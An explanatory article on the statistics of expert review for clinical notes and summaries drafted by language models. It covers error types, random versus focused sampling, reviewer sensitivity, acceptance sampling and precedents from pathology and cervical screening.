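# Expert spot-checking of clinical text written by language models: how much is needed

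## Model-written clinical text and how experts check it

Clinical text includes visit notes, discharge instructions, summaries of patients' charts and replies to patients' messages. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text on request, now draft a growing share of it. The most familiar tool, the ambient scribe, records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. Because the drafts contain errors, clinicians check them, and health systems have to decide how much checking to pay for.

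In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association asked US physicians which uses of AI they had brought into their practice. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent named discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20 percent in 2024, and 28 percent named billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share naming chart summaries rose from 12 to 28 percent, and the share naming draft replies to patients rose from 9 to 19 percent. More than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, a professional network for doctors that also offers them AI tools, use AI every day, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*. That figure includes searches of the medical literature, so it is a poor guide to how many notes a model drafted.

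In Utah, models also make decisions. A chatbot from the company Doctronic asks patients about their medicines and medical history, confirms in a national pharmacy database that they have a valid prescription, and can then renew it. Doctors reviewed every order in the first phase, and the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also covered pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

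An output is one finished item from a model, such as a note, summary, message or renewal decision. In full review, an expert looks at every output, before or after it takes effect. In a spot check, an expert looks at only a sample of outputs, and the sampling fraction is the share of outputs in that sample, such as five percent. The two methods can be combined. For example, the physician who saw the patient reads and signs each note, and a quality team later rechecks a few of them.

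### An invented note with three errors

Suppose a 71-year-old man comes in about his blood pressure. He mentions that he has lost five kilograms since the summer without trying and that he is tired all the time. The doctor orders blood tests to look into it, adds the blood-pressure drug amlodipine at 5 mg a day, and asks him to come back in four weeks. The scribe produces this draft:

> Follow-up of high blood pressure. Home readings average 158/92 on lisinopril 20 mg daily. Advised to limit alcohol. Plan: add amlodipine 10 mg once daily. Blood tests. Return in four weeks.

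Nobody spoke about alcohol, so the draft's sentence about it is a hallucination, a statement that the source conversation or record does not support. The draft also leaves out the weight loss and the tiredness. This is an omission, because both are clinically relevant and were in the source. Finally, the draft gives the dose of amlodipine as twice what the doctor prescribed.

How the wrong dose is classified depends on the form the reviewer fills in. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) gave 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, a form with four kinds of error. An accidental inclusion is real content from the visit that the draft gets wrong or credits to the wrong person. A hallucination is inaccurate content that nobody discussed. An omission is anything the physician would have included when writing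 without the AI, and bias is content, or a gap, that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. A physician could classify the 10 mg as an accidental inclusion, because the drug was discussed, or as a hallucination, because nobody mentioned that dose. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a study of simulated medication histories, uses only two categories, commission (wrong content) and omission (missing content). It found 36 errors of commission and 10 of omission in 2,160 data points. When the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergy, the error was counted as commission, although it also left the allergy out of the record.

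Definitions of this kind partly explain why published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) attributes this range to differences in task and method. The unit also matters. The low figure matches a result from Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of them. If such errors fell independently, about a quarter of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26). An error rate is the share of outputs, or of sentences, that contain a defined kind of error, and it means little unless both the unit and the kind of error are known.

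The physicians in the Davis pilot graded each error's severity separately from its type, on a scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk), based on the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave got a 0. An improper medication dose in the plan got a 4, and so did a draft that left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change. By these standards, the hallucination in the invented note is trivial, while the omission and the wrong dose are serious, meaning they could harm the patient if left uncorrected. The grades are not exact. One draft wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the physician who graded it gave that error a 5, one point more than the other dosing error. Taylor and colleagues left the grading to each physician's judgment of the particular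 visit and warn that scores could vary between institutions.

### What the reviewer compares the note with

Nothing in the invented draft looks wrong. Amlodipine comes in 10 mg tablets, blood tests are routine for a patient on blood-pressure drugs, and doctors often advise such patients to drink less. Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), clinicians at a cardiology clinic that keeps its notes in Dutch report that the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". But a model produces likely text, and a likely dose in the right place reads the same whether or not the doctor ordered it. Omissions are even harder to spot, because the note doesn't show what was left out. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that turning a transcript into a record takes judgment about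 what can safely be omitted. A reader who has only the finished note cannot check that judgment.

The reviewer needs a reference standard to judge the output against. For a scribe's note, the natural choice is the recording or its transcript, and for a chart summary, it is the full record. A renewal decision has no text to match, so the closest thing to a right answer is the verdict of several doctors who review the same case. If they disagree, the case goes to adjudication, in which they discuss it or another reviewer, usually a senior one, decides.

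Memory is a weaker standard than a transcript for checking a draft. The physicians in the Davis pilot judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers check notes against transcripts instead. A physician who has forgotten a patient's remark about weight loss will not notice that the draft omits it. But the physician also knows things a recording doesn't capture, such as what the examination showed and what he or she meant to write.

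The human review used as the standard can also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of hospital uses of generative AI, describes a test in which a model and human reviewers extracted the same data for quality reports. Of ten disagreements, four turned out to be mistakes in the manual review. Treating the manual review as correct by definition would have counted those four as model errors.

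### Correcting, estimating and noticing change

Expert review can correct individual outputs, for example by fixing a wrong dose before it reaches the pharmacy. It can estimate the error rate, which a hospital needs to decide whether a tool is fit to use. It can also detect changes in that rate, which may occur when the vendor updates the model, a new clinic with different patients starts using it, or doctors become less careful.

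Checking a random five percent of notes corrects few errors. If 40 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 will include two of them on average, and the other 38 will stay in patients' records however expert the reviewer is. The same 50 notes are much more useful for estimating the error rate, because they represent the 950 that nobody read, although the sample size limits how low a rate they can detect. Repeating the sample every month can also reveal changes in the rate. Sampling protects later patients too if the findings lead someone to repair or withdraw the tool.

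Hospitals easily confuse auditing a sample of notes with reviewing every note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians at a single medical group audited a random sample of their own notes and considered the scribe safe, as long as someone reviewed each note before submission. Their judgment depended on full review, but clinicians who check every draft still miss some errors.

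A hospital needs to keep its checking consistent to notice changes in the text, because a stricter reviewer will record more errors even if the text is no worse. Some health systems would like to track a measure that takes less work, the share of words that physicians change before signing, which vendors can supply for every note. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking it alongside physicians' ratings. Wang and Wang note that a low edit rate may mean good drafts, superficial review or too much trust in the machine, so the measure is ambiguous on its own.

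### Random, convenience and focused samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the reviewed notes can represent the rest. A convenience sample consists of whatever was easy to get. In the Davis pilot, for example, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7 percent. They had volunteered for the pilot and were asked to evaluate ten notes on each of two days, but most evaluated fewer than twenty. Early adopters may edit, speak or choose patients differently from their colleagues, and a physician short of time may skip the long, complicated visits. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased their results. A larger sample collected the same way would not remove any such bias.

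Focused review checks the outputs that are more likely to contain errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 notes record a change of medication and 20 of these contain a serious error, as do 20 of the other 800. Checking 50 notes from the medication group will find five serious errors on average, compared with two in a random 50. However, the resulting error rate of 10 percent applies only to the medication group and is two and a half times the clinic's overall rate of 4 percent. Focused review also misses the half of the serious errors that are in notes nobody thought risky. Wang and Wang therefore recommend using both random and risk-targeted audits.

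### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of real errors that a reviewer notices, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer passes as correct. With at most one error per note, and a true error rate of *p*, the share of notes that the reviewer flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

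If 40 of 1,000 notes are bad, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent who reads them all would flag 28 of the bad notes and about 19 of the good ones. The apparent error rate would be 4.7 percent, close to the true 4 percent only because the 12 missed notes and the false alarms nearly offset each other. If a colleague then checked every flag against the recording and removed the false ones, the apparent rate would drop to 2.8 percent. This understates the problem because nobody has rechecked the notes that the first reviewer passed.

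Measuring sensitivity takes notes whose errors somebody already knows. Where there are none, researchers usually report how well two reviewers agree. Raw agreement flatters them when errors are rare, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of outputs on which the two reviewers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged outputs at random at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers read 100 notes. Both flag the same 5, each flags another 5 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90 notes, so Pₒ is 0.90. Each flags 10 percent, so Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

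The quality-report test that Wang and Wang describe also had 90 percent agreement, but its kappa was 0.82. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 44 percent, so the same raw agreement was a much better result there. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) evaluated model answers to questions about care after childbirth. Three experienced clinicians trained together on the scale and then rated the answers independently, but their reliability on correctness and safety was poor, as measured by the intraclass correlation (a relative of kappa for numerical scores). Most answers to the standard guideline questions had scored high, so the raters had little to agree on except small differences. A low value can therefore come from uniformly good outputs as well as from careless raters, and a high value does not prove that the raters are right, since two people can overlook the same wrong dose.

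### How many experts and outputs studies have used

Most published evaluations are small. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people rated model outputs, and most of the studies had 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a mistake can do the most damage, had a median of 2 evaluators and 22 outputs. With 22 outputs, one more or one fewer error changes the estimated error rate by 4.5 percentage points. Only 41 of the 142 studies stated that raters were blinded to whether a model or a person had written the text, and just 5 used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters.

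*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a newer review of 71 studies published up to July 2025, found panels that were hardly larger. Twenty-two studies used one or two evaluators, another 25 used three to five, and in most cases the evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. Khoruzhaya and colleagues' checklist for studies of medical summaries requires at least two independent experts for each review and a justification of the sample size, so a fair number of existing studies only just meet the minimum number of experts or fall below it.

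Both reviews cover research evaluations, mostly of answers to medical questions, and contain little about routine checks in a working clinic. The set of studies that Yang, Ko and Woo collected includes none on clinical documentation from before 2025, and 70 of the 71 studies tested versions of ChatGPT that are now old. Sixteen of the 26 clinical studies assessed factual correctness, but only 2 assessed whether an output could cause harm. This is the most important gap for spot checking, because raters have to grade the severity of errors before anyone can calculate a rate of serious ones.

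## What a random five-percent sample can and cannot detect

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe drafts 2,000 notes a month. A quality team picks 100 of them (five percent) at random and compares each one with the recording of the visit. A note counts as bad if it contains a serious error. For now, assume the team recognises every bad note it reads and never flags a good one.

Each note has a 5 percent chance of landing in the sample, so each bad note has a 95 percent chance of escaping it. If the month produced D bad notes, they all escape with a probability of about 0.95ᴰ, which gives

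chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.95ᴰ

With 20 bad notes, an error rate of 1 percent, the team has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. With 2 bad notes the chance is 10 percent, and it reaches 95 percent only when there are 59. (The formula treats the draws as independent. An exact calculation, which allows for the team never drawing the same note twice, gives 58.)

On average, 95 percent of the bad notes go unread, however many there are. If the team read 200 notes in the month with 20 bad ones, its chance of finding at least one would rise to 88 percent, but about 18 would still go unread. If a particular dangerous mistake appears in one note a month, the team would have to sample at five percent for 14 months to have a better than even chance of seeing an example.

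### The rule of three

In some months the team will find nothing wrong. If the scribe's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

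If a random sample of 100 notes contains no errors, the upper bound on the share of all notes with errors is 3 percent. If the true share were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no errors.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this rule of three in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Statistical software may give a higher upper limit for the same data, such as 3.6 percent for 100 clean notes. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, but a count of zero has no lower end, so the software's limit carries 97.5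 percent confidence.

This rule makes published findings of no dangerous errors less impressive. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, a study of chatbot answers about cosmetic dentistry, reviewers found no dangerous misinformation in 80 answers from each of two models. For either model, that result is compatible with a rate as high as 3.7 percent, or one dangerous answer in 27. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* reported no dangerous recommendations in 804 evaluations, which gives an upper bound of 0.4 percent. That bound doesn't hold for each model separately, because the evaluations pool several models. The evaluations also include 105 with critical errors, ten of them missed red flags, so the finding of no dangerous recommendations depends heavily on how narrowly the scoring guide defines "dangerous".

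### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The total number of notes does not appear in the formula. A clean sample of 100 gives the same 3 percent bound whether the clinic wrote 2,000 notes or 200,000. A fixed percentage, on the other hand, gives very different protection to clinics of different sizes:

| Notes a month | Five percent of them | Upper bound if all are good |
| --- | --- | --- |
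| 200 | 10 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The three results are close in absolute numbers. A clean five-percent sample is compatible with 50 bad notes at the smallest clinic and just under 60 at the other two. That many would be a small fraction of a hospital network's output, but 50 bad notes would be a quarter of the output of a practice that writes 200. The small practice should therefore review a larger share, while the network could review far less than five percent and still estimate its error rate well.

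The percentage does matter once the sample is a large part of the whole. If the small practice reviews 100 of its 200 notes and finds nothing wrong, at most 4 of the other 100 are likely to be bad, so the upper bound is 2 percent of all notes instead of 3. Few clinics that use a scribe review close to half of their notes a second time.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a given error rate at 95 percent confidence. The third column of the next table assumes a reviewer who notices only 60 percent of bad notes.

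| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed, perfect reviewer | Clean reviews needed, reviewer who notices 60% | Time at 100 reviews a month, perfect reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 3 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 30 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 | 25 years |

Ruling out an error rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many reviews. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing a draft. If a review takes as long, the hypothetical clinic's monthly sample takes 7.5 hours, and ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 225 hours. Ruling out 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 reviews, which the clinic could not complete within a year even by reviewing every note, since it writes only 24,000.

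Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 for tests of whether AI models produce harmful responses. Kaur also considers a harder task, telling a rate of 1 percent from a rate of half a percent. Suppose the clinic thinks the two rates are equally likely before it reviews any notes. If it then reviews a hundred notes and finds no errors, the odds of the higher rate fall from 1:1 to about 0.6:1, a probability of 38 percent. Halving the odds takes 138 error-free notes, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. A month's sample can therefore barely test a vendor's claim to have halved an error rate of 1 percent.

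### When the sample contains an error, or the clinic already knows something

The rule of three applies only when the sample contains no errors, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists as one of its shortcomings. If the team finds one bad note in 100, the exact upper bound is 4.7 percent, and if it finds two, the bound is 6.2 percent. The same paper warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose that none of the 100 notes contains a wrong dose, a serious omission or a serious hallucination. Adding a 3 percent bound for each error would give 9 percent, but the bound for a note having any of them is still 3 percent, because all 100 notes are free of all three.

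A more basic objection is that the bound ignores what the clinic knew before it drew the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting that knowledge into a prior distribution, which describes how likely each error rate seemed beforehand, and updating it with the new data. The paper holds that "It is better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a clinic comparing the scribe with dictation could reject the safer tool only because its shorter record gives it a higher upper bound.

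If an earlier audit of the same scribe found 5 bad notes in 500, the clinic can combine it with this month's 100 clean notes and lower the upper bound on the share of bad notes from 3 percent to about 1.7 percent. This is valid only if the old notes resemble the new ones, and they may not, because vendors change their models. When two people would choose different priors, the bound from this month's notes alone has the advantage that both can check it.

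### Reviewers who miss errors

So far the team has recognised every bad note. Suppose instead that its reviewers notice 60 percent of them. A bad note now has to land in the sample and also catch the reviewer's attention, so its chance of discovery drops from 5 percent to 3 percent. With 20 bad notes in the month, the team's chance of finding at least one falls from 64 to 46 percent. A clean sample is weaker evidence too:

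upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

For 100 notes that is 3/60, or 5 percent.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan how many records of AI agents at work to read. To rule out a flaw rate of 5 percent, they needed 59 records with no flaws found if the reviewer was perfect, about 75 if the reviewer noticed 80 percent of flaws, and about 120 if the reviewer noticed half. They assumed no false alarms because several people would verify every flag.

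There is little evidence on how many errors clinicians notice, and the share they notice varies with the kind of error. In older notes made by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to a study cited by *For the record*. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. Six readings of one error are too few to establish how reliably physicians catch errors.

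Measuring sensitivity properly takes many known errors. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed positives, which is enough to estimate a true sensitivity of 85 percent to within 8.5 points. At an error rate of 1 percent, a clinic would have to examine 10,000 notes with a near-perfect method to collect that many. It could instead plant errors in good notes, but these may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. Mohl and colleagues also made artificial flaws, but they used them only to develop their automated checks and left them out of the reported results.

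### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Reviewers also flag good notes, and the previous section's formula for the flagged share allows for this. Solving that formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two people who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

estimated error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

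Their subject was disease screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how many people are ill.

If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 5 of 100 notes, the corrected error rate is 0.03/0.58, or 5.2 percent, almost the same as the raw figure. With 3 flags, the estimate falls to 1.7 percent. With 2 flags it is zero, because this reviewer would wrongly flag 2 notes on average even if all 100 were good. With 1 flag it is −1.7 percent, which is impossible for an error rate.

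Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does whenever the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. Errors can still be present when the estimate is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction could not recover any of them because it scales up the flagged share, which was zero.

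According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. This happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the reviewer does little better than guessing. With 60 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, each additional flag in 100 notes would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

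Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for doing this with automated judges, and the algebra is the same for people. Suppose the clinic measured its reviewer's sensitivity of 60 percent on 50 notes known to be bad and specificity of 98 percent on 100 known to be good. If the reviewer flags 5 of 100 notes, the estimated share of bad notes is 5.2 percent, but the formula gives a 95 percent interval from zero to about 17 percent.

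A clinic can avoid much of this by checking every flag against the recording. Specificity is then close to 100 percent, and the clinic only has to divide the confirmed error rate by sensitivity. With 60 percent sensitivity, 3 confirmed errors in 100 notes give an estimated error rate of 5 percent. Checking five flags takes perhaps half an hour, whereas finding the missed errors would require rereading the other 95 notes. The correction also assumes that sensitivity is the same for all notes. Because omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements, the clinic would do better to measure and correct the two separately.

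### Notes from the same clinician

A team may find it easier to read many notes from a few clinicians than to draw at random from all 2,000. Suppose twenty clinicians write 100 notes each, and the team reads 20 notes from each of five. Notes by one clinician tend to share faults because they reflect the same voice, specialty and habits, so the twentieth note from a clinician adds less information than the first.

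Statisticians describe this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two notes by the same clinician are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if each clinician's notes are either all good or all bad. With m notes from each clinician,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of notes divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for 20 notes each is 2.9. The 100 notes then carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the upper bound for a clean sample rises from 3 percent to nearly 9.

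As an extreme example, suppose a clinic has 20 clinicians with 100 notes each. The scribe handles one clinician's accent badly and makes serious errors in 60 of that clinician's notes, but everyone else's notes have no errors. The clinic's overall error rate is then 3 percent. A team that reviews five clinicians chosen at random has a 75 percent chance of leaving this one out and finding nothing, while a team that draws 100 notes at random from the whole clinic has only a 5 percent chance of missing all 60.

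If the sample is truly random, clustering of errors, however strong, doesn't weaken conclusions about this month's notes. It matters when the clinic wants to generalise to other clinicians, for instance before giving the scribe to a second department. Taylor and colleagues had 356 reviewed notes from 31 physicians, an average of between 11 and 12 each. If ρ were 0.1, those notes would be equivalent to about 174 independent notes for predicting how the scribe would serve other physicians, and somewhat fewer if some physicians contributed many more notes than others.

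Correcting for clustering can change a study's conclusion. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which concerns AI review of computer code, a result on planted defects no longer held after the correction. The correction can be made without knowing ρ by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, whose data came from 82 scientific papers, drew 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time. A clinic could resample clinicians in the same way, but only if its sample contains some errors. If the sample has no errors, every resample will have none either, and the interval will wrongly shrink to zero.

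### Accepting or rejecting a month's notes

The clinic also needs a rule for acting on what it finds. Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defective items in the sample. A single sampling plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, the largest number of defective items in the sample at which the inspector still accepts the batch. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

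Suppose the clinic reviews 100 notes and accepts the month if at most one is bad. If the team rejects the month, it reads the other 1,900. The chance of acceptance is the chance of zero bad notes plus the chance of exactly one:

chance of acceptance = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹

The table compares this plan with a stricter one and a more lenient one.

| True error rate | Accept only if none is bad | Accept if at most one is bad | Accept if at most two are bad |
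| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 74% | 92% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% | 68% |
| 3% | 5% | 19% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4% | 12% |

Suppose the clinic would tolerate a scribe with a 1 percent error rate but not one with a 5 percent rate. The middle plan nearly always catches the intolerable scribe, but it also rejects the tolerable one in about one month in four. Those rejections raise the average workload for the tolerable scribe to about 600 notes a month, six times the planned 100. Requiring a sample with no errors would reject the tolerable scribe in most months.

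A somewhat larger sample reduces both kinds of error. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, planners commonly allow a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad one. If a good month has 1 percent bad notes and a bad month has 5 percent, the smallest plan that meets both limits is to review 132 notes and accept the month if no more than three are bad. Under this plan, 96 percent of months with the 1 percent rate pass, as do 10 percent of months with the 5 percent rate.

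The statisticians Dodge and Romig designed plans around the quality that remains after inspection. According to the standards body ASTM, inspectors remove all defective items from rejected batches, so the average quality after inspection depends on both the incoming quality and how much they screen out. At the invented clinic, with at most one bad note allowed in 100, a scribe with an error rate of 1.6 percent would leave an average of about 0.8 percent of notes uncorrected. This is the highest average for any error rate, because a better scribe makes fewer errors and a worse one triggers full review so often that fewer remain. At an incoming rate of 5 percent, only about 0.2 percent of notes stay bad on average.

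These figures assume that full review removes every error, but reviewers who notice 60 percent of the bad notes would leave the other 40 percent in the rejected months. The figures also assume that notes are corrected before anyone acts on them. A factory can hold a batch until inspection is finished, but a pharmacy may fill a prescription within an hour of the visit, and correcting the note at the end of the month does not undo a wrong dose. Acceptance sampling fits better where outputs can wait, such as chart summaries prepared for next week's appointments.

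ISO's scheme starts with normal inspection, switches to tightened inspection if quality gets worse, and stops using samples to accept batches if the problem persists. Consistently good results allow smaller samples, and since the 2026 edition a producer can move from normal inspection to leaving some batches uninspected. ISO intends the procedure for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and applies it separately to each producer or process if there are several. A clinic with two scribes from different vendors would therefore need two samples. A major model update arguably creates a new process too, and if so, the clinic should not carry over the reduced inspection allowed for the old model.

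### Detecting a change in the error rate

Suppose the scribe's usual error rate is 2 percent and an update raises it to 4 percent. The team investigates whenever it finds at least five bad notes in its monthly sample of 100. Before the update, chance alone causes a false alarm about once every 20 months. After the update, the sample contains four bad notes on average, one below the threshold, so the alarm goes off in only 37 percent of months. The average wait for an alarm is 2.7 months, and in a quarter of cases there is still none after three. Each month at the higher rate produces 40 more bad notes than the old model would have.

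Lowering the threshold to four raises the monthly chance of detection to 57 percent but also causes a false alarm in one month out of seven. Only a larger sample improves detection without many more false alarms. With 400 notes and a threshold of 13, the team would notice the change in 81 percent of months and have false alarms in 6 percent. The clinic could save effort by drawing the larger sample just after a known update and returning to 100 notes later, but this wouldn't help detect changes the vendor doesn't announce.

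Missed errors make the delay longer. If reviewers notice 60 percent of bad notes, the recorded rate rises from 1.2 to 2.4 percent when the true rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, and the threshold of five triggers an alarm in only 9 percent of months. If reviewers noticed 80 percent of errors before the update and 40 percent after it, they would record 1.6 percent both times and miss the change completely. Planting a few known errors in each month's sample would give the clinic some warning that reviewers were missing more.

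Slow detection also limits what a clinic can conclude from old audits. The invented clinic needs 30 months of clean samples to rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent, and it can combine those samples only if the rate stayed the same throughout. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a paper on automated decisions about suspected fraud, allows for drift in the error rate. If the clinic's limit is 5 percent and the rate may have risen by 2 percentage points since the audit, the audit has to rule out a rate of 3 percent, which takes 99 clean reviews instead of 59. If the rate may have risen by 5 points or more, no number of old clean reviews is enough.

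## Random and focused review in pathology, cervical screening and radiology

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and cells, and radiologists, who interpret scans, were re-reading some of each other's work decades before language models drafted clinical notes. Some reviewed cases chosen at random, and others reviewed cases where they expected mistakes. Both professions also learned how often the second reader misses an error, or notices it but doesn't report it.

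### Surgical pathology

Surgical pathologists examine tissue from biopsies and operations. According to *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995), quality assurance in the field had mostly meant reviewing past cases chosen at random. Stephen Raab and colleagues later compared this kind of audit with a focused one at a single institution. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped fund the work, summarises the results in *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*.

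Over five years, pathologists gave a second reading to nearly 7,500 random cases, 3.5 percent of the institution's total. They then spent a year on a focused review of 380 consecutive cases from five subspecialties where diagnosis is difficult. They called an error major if it was likely to affect treatment, for example when the diagnosis changed from benign to malignant.

| | Random review | Focused review |
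| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases read | about 7,500 | 380 |
| Errors found | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors found | 27 (0.4%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Cases read per error | 38 | 8 |
| Cases read per major error | 278 | 32 |

For each case read, the focused review found five times as many errors and almost nine times as many major ones. Difficult cases may take longer to read, but the focused review would still find more major errors per hour unless its cases took almost nine times as long. The difference in major errors is also too large to be due to chance. The focused review found 12 in 380 cases, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 5.5 percent, far above the rate in the random review.

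Part of the gap may have other causes. The two reviews covered different years, and a pathologist who knows that a case comes from a difficult subspecialty may look harder. The reviews also counted a second pathologist's disagreement with the first as an "error", and in some subspecialties pathologists often disagree without either being clearly wrong. AHRQ presents the focused review partly as a way to find out where such disagreement is common.

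The pathologists' choice of subspecialties was only partly right. The major error rate was 6 percent in the worst of the five and zero in two others. If the 380 cases were split evenly, each subspecialty had about 76, and finding no major errors in 76 cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 percent. Even so, a laboratory that relied on its experts' sense of where errors were likely would have spent much of its effort on subspecialties with few major errors to find.

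The random review covered a much larger share of the work but still left nearly all of it unreviewed. If its 7,500 cases were 3.5 percent of the total, the institution handled about 214,000 cases in five years. At the sample's error rate, about 770 of those contained a major error, and the audit found 27 of them. The 1995 paper describes a different use of focused review, in which a second pathologist read every diagnostic biopsy before the final report went out. This covered 2,694 biopsies in six months, or 55 percent of all cases, and the second pathologist could correct a diagnosis before anyone treated the patient based on it.

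### The ten-percent rule for cervical smears

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer or of changes that can lead to it. Most slides have none. A false negative, an abnormal slide that the laboratory reports as normal, can delay treatment for years. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how press coverage of poor laboratories in the 1980s and charges of lax enforcement helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The regulations under that law include the ten-percent rule.

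The current US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274 (in the eCFR, the online edition), requires laboratories to re-examine slides from at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners call negative. The laboratory must choose these cases at random from its whole caseload but include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and it must finish the review before it reports the results. The regulation gives no reason for the 10 percent figure, which has no obvious statistical basis, since a fixed percentage protects large laboratories far better than small ones.

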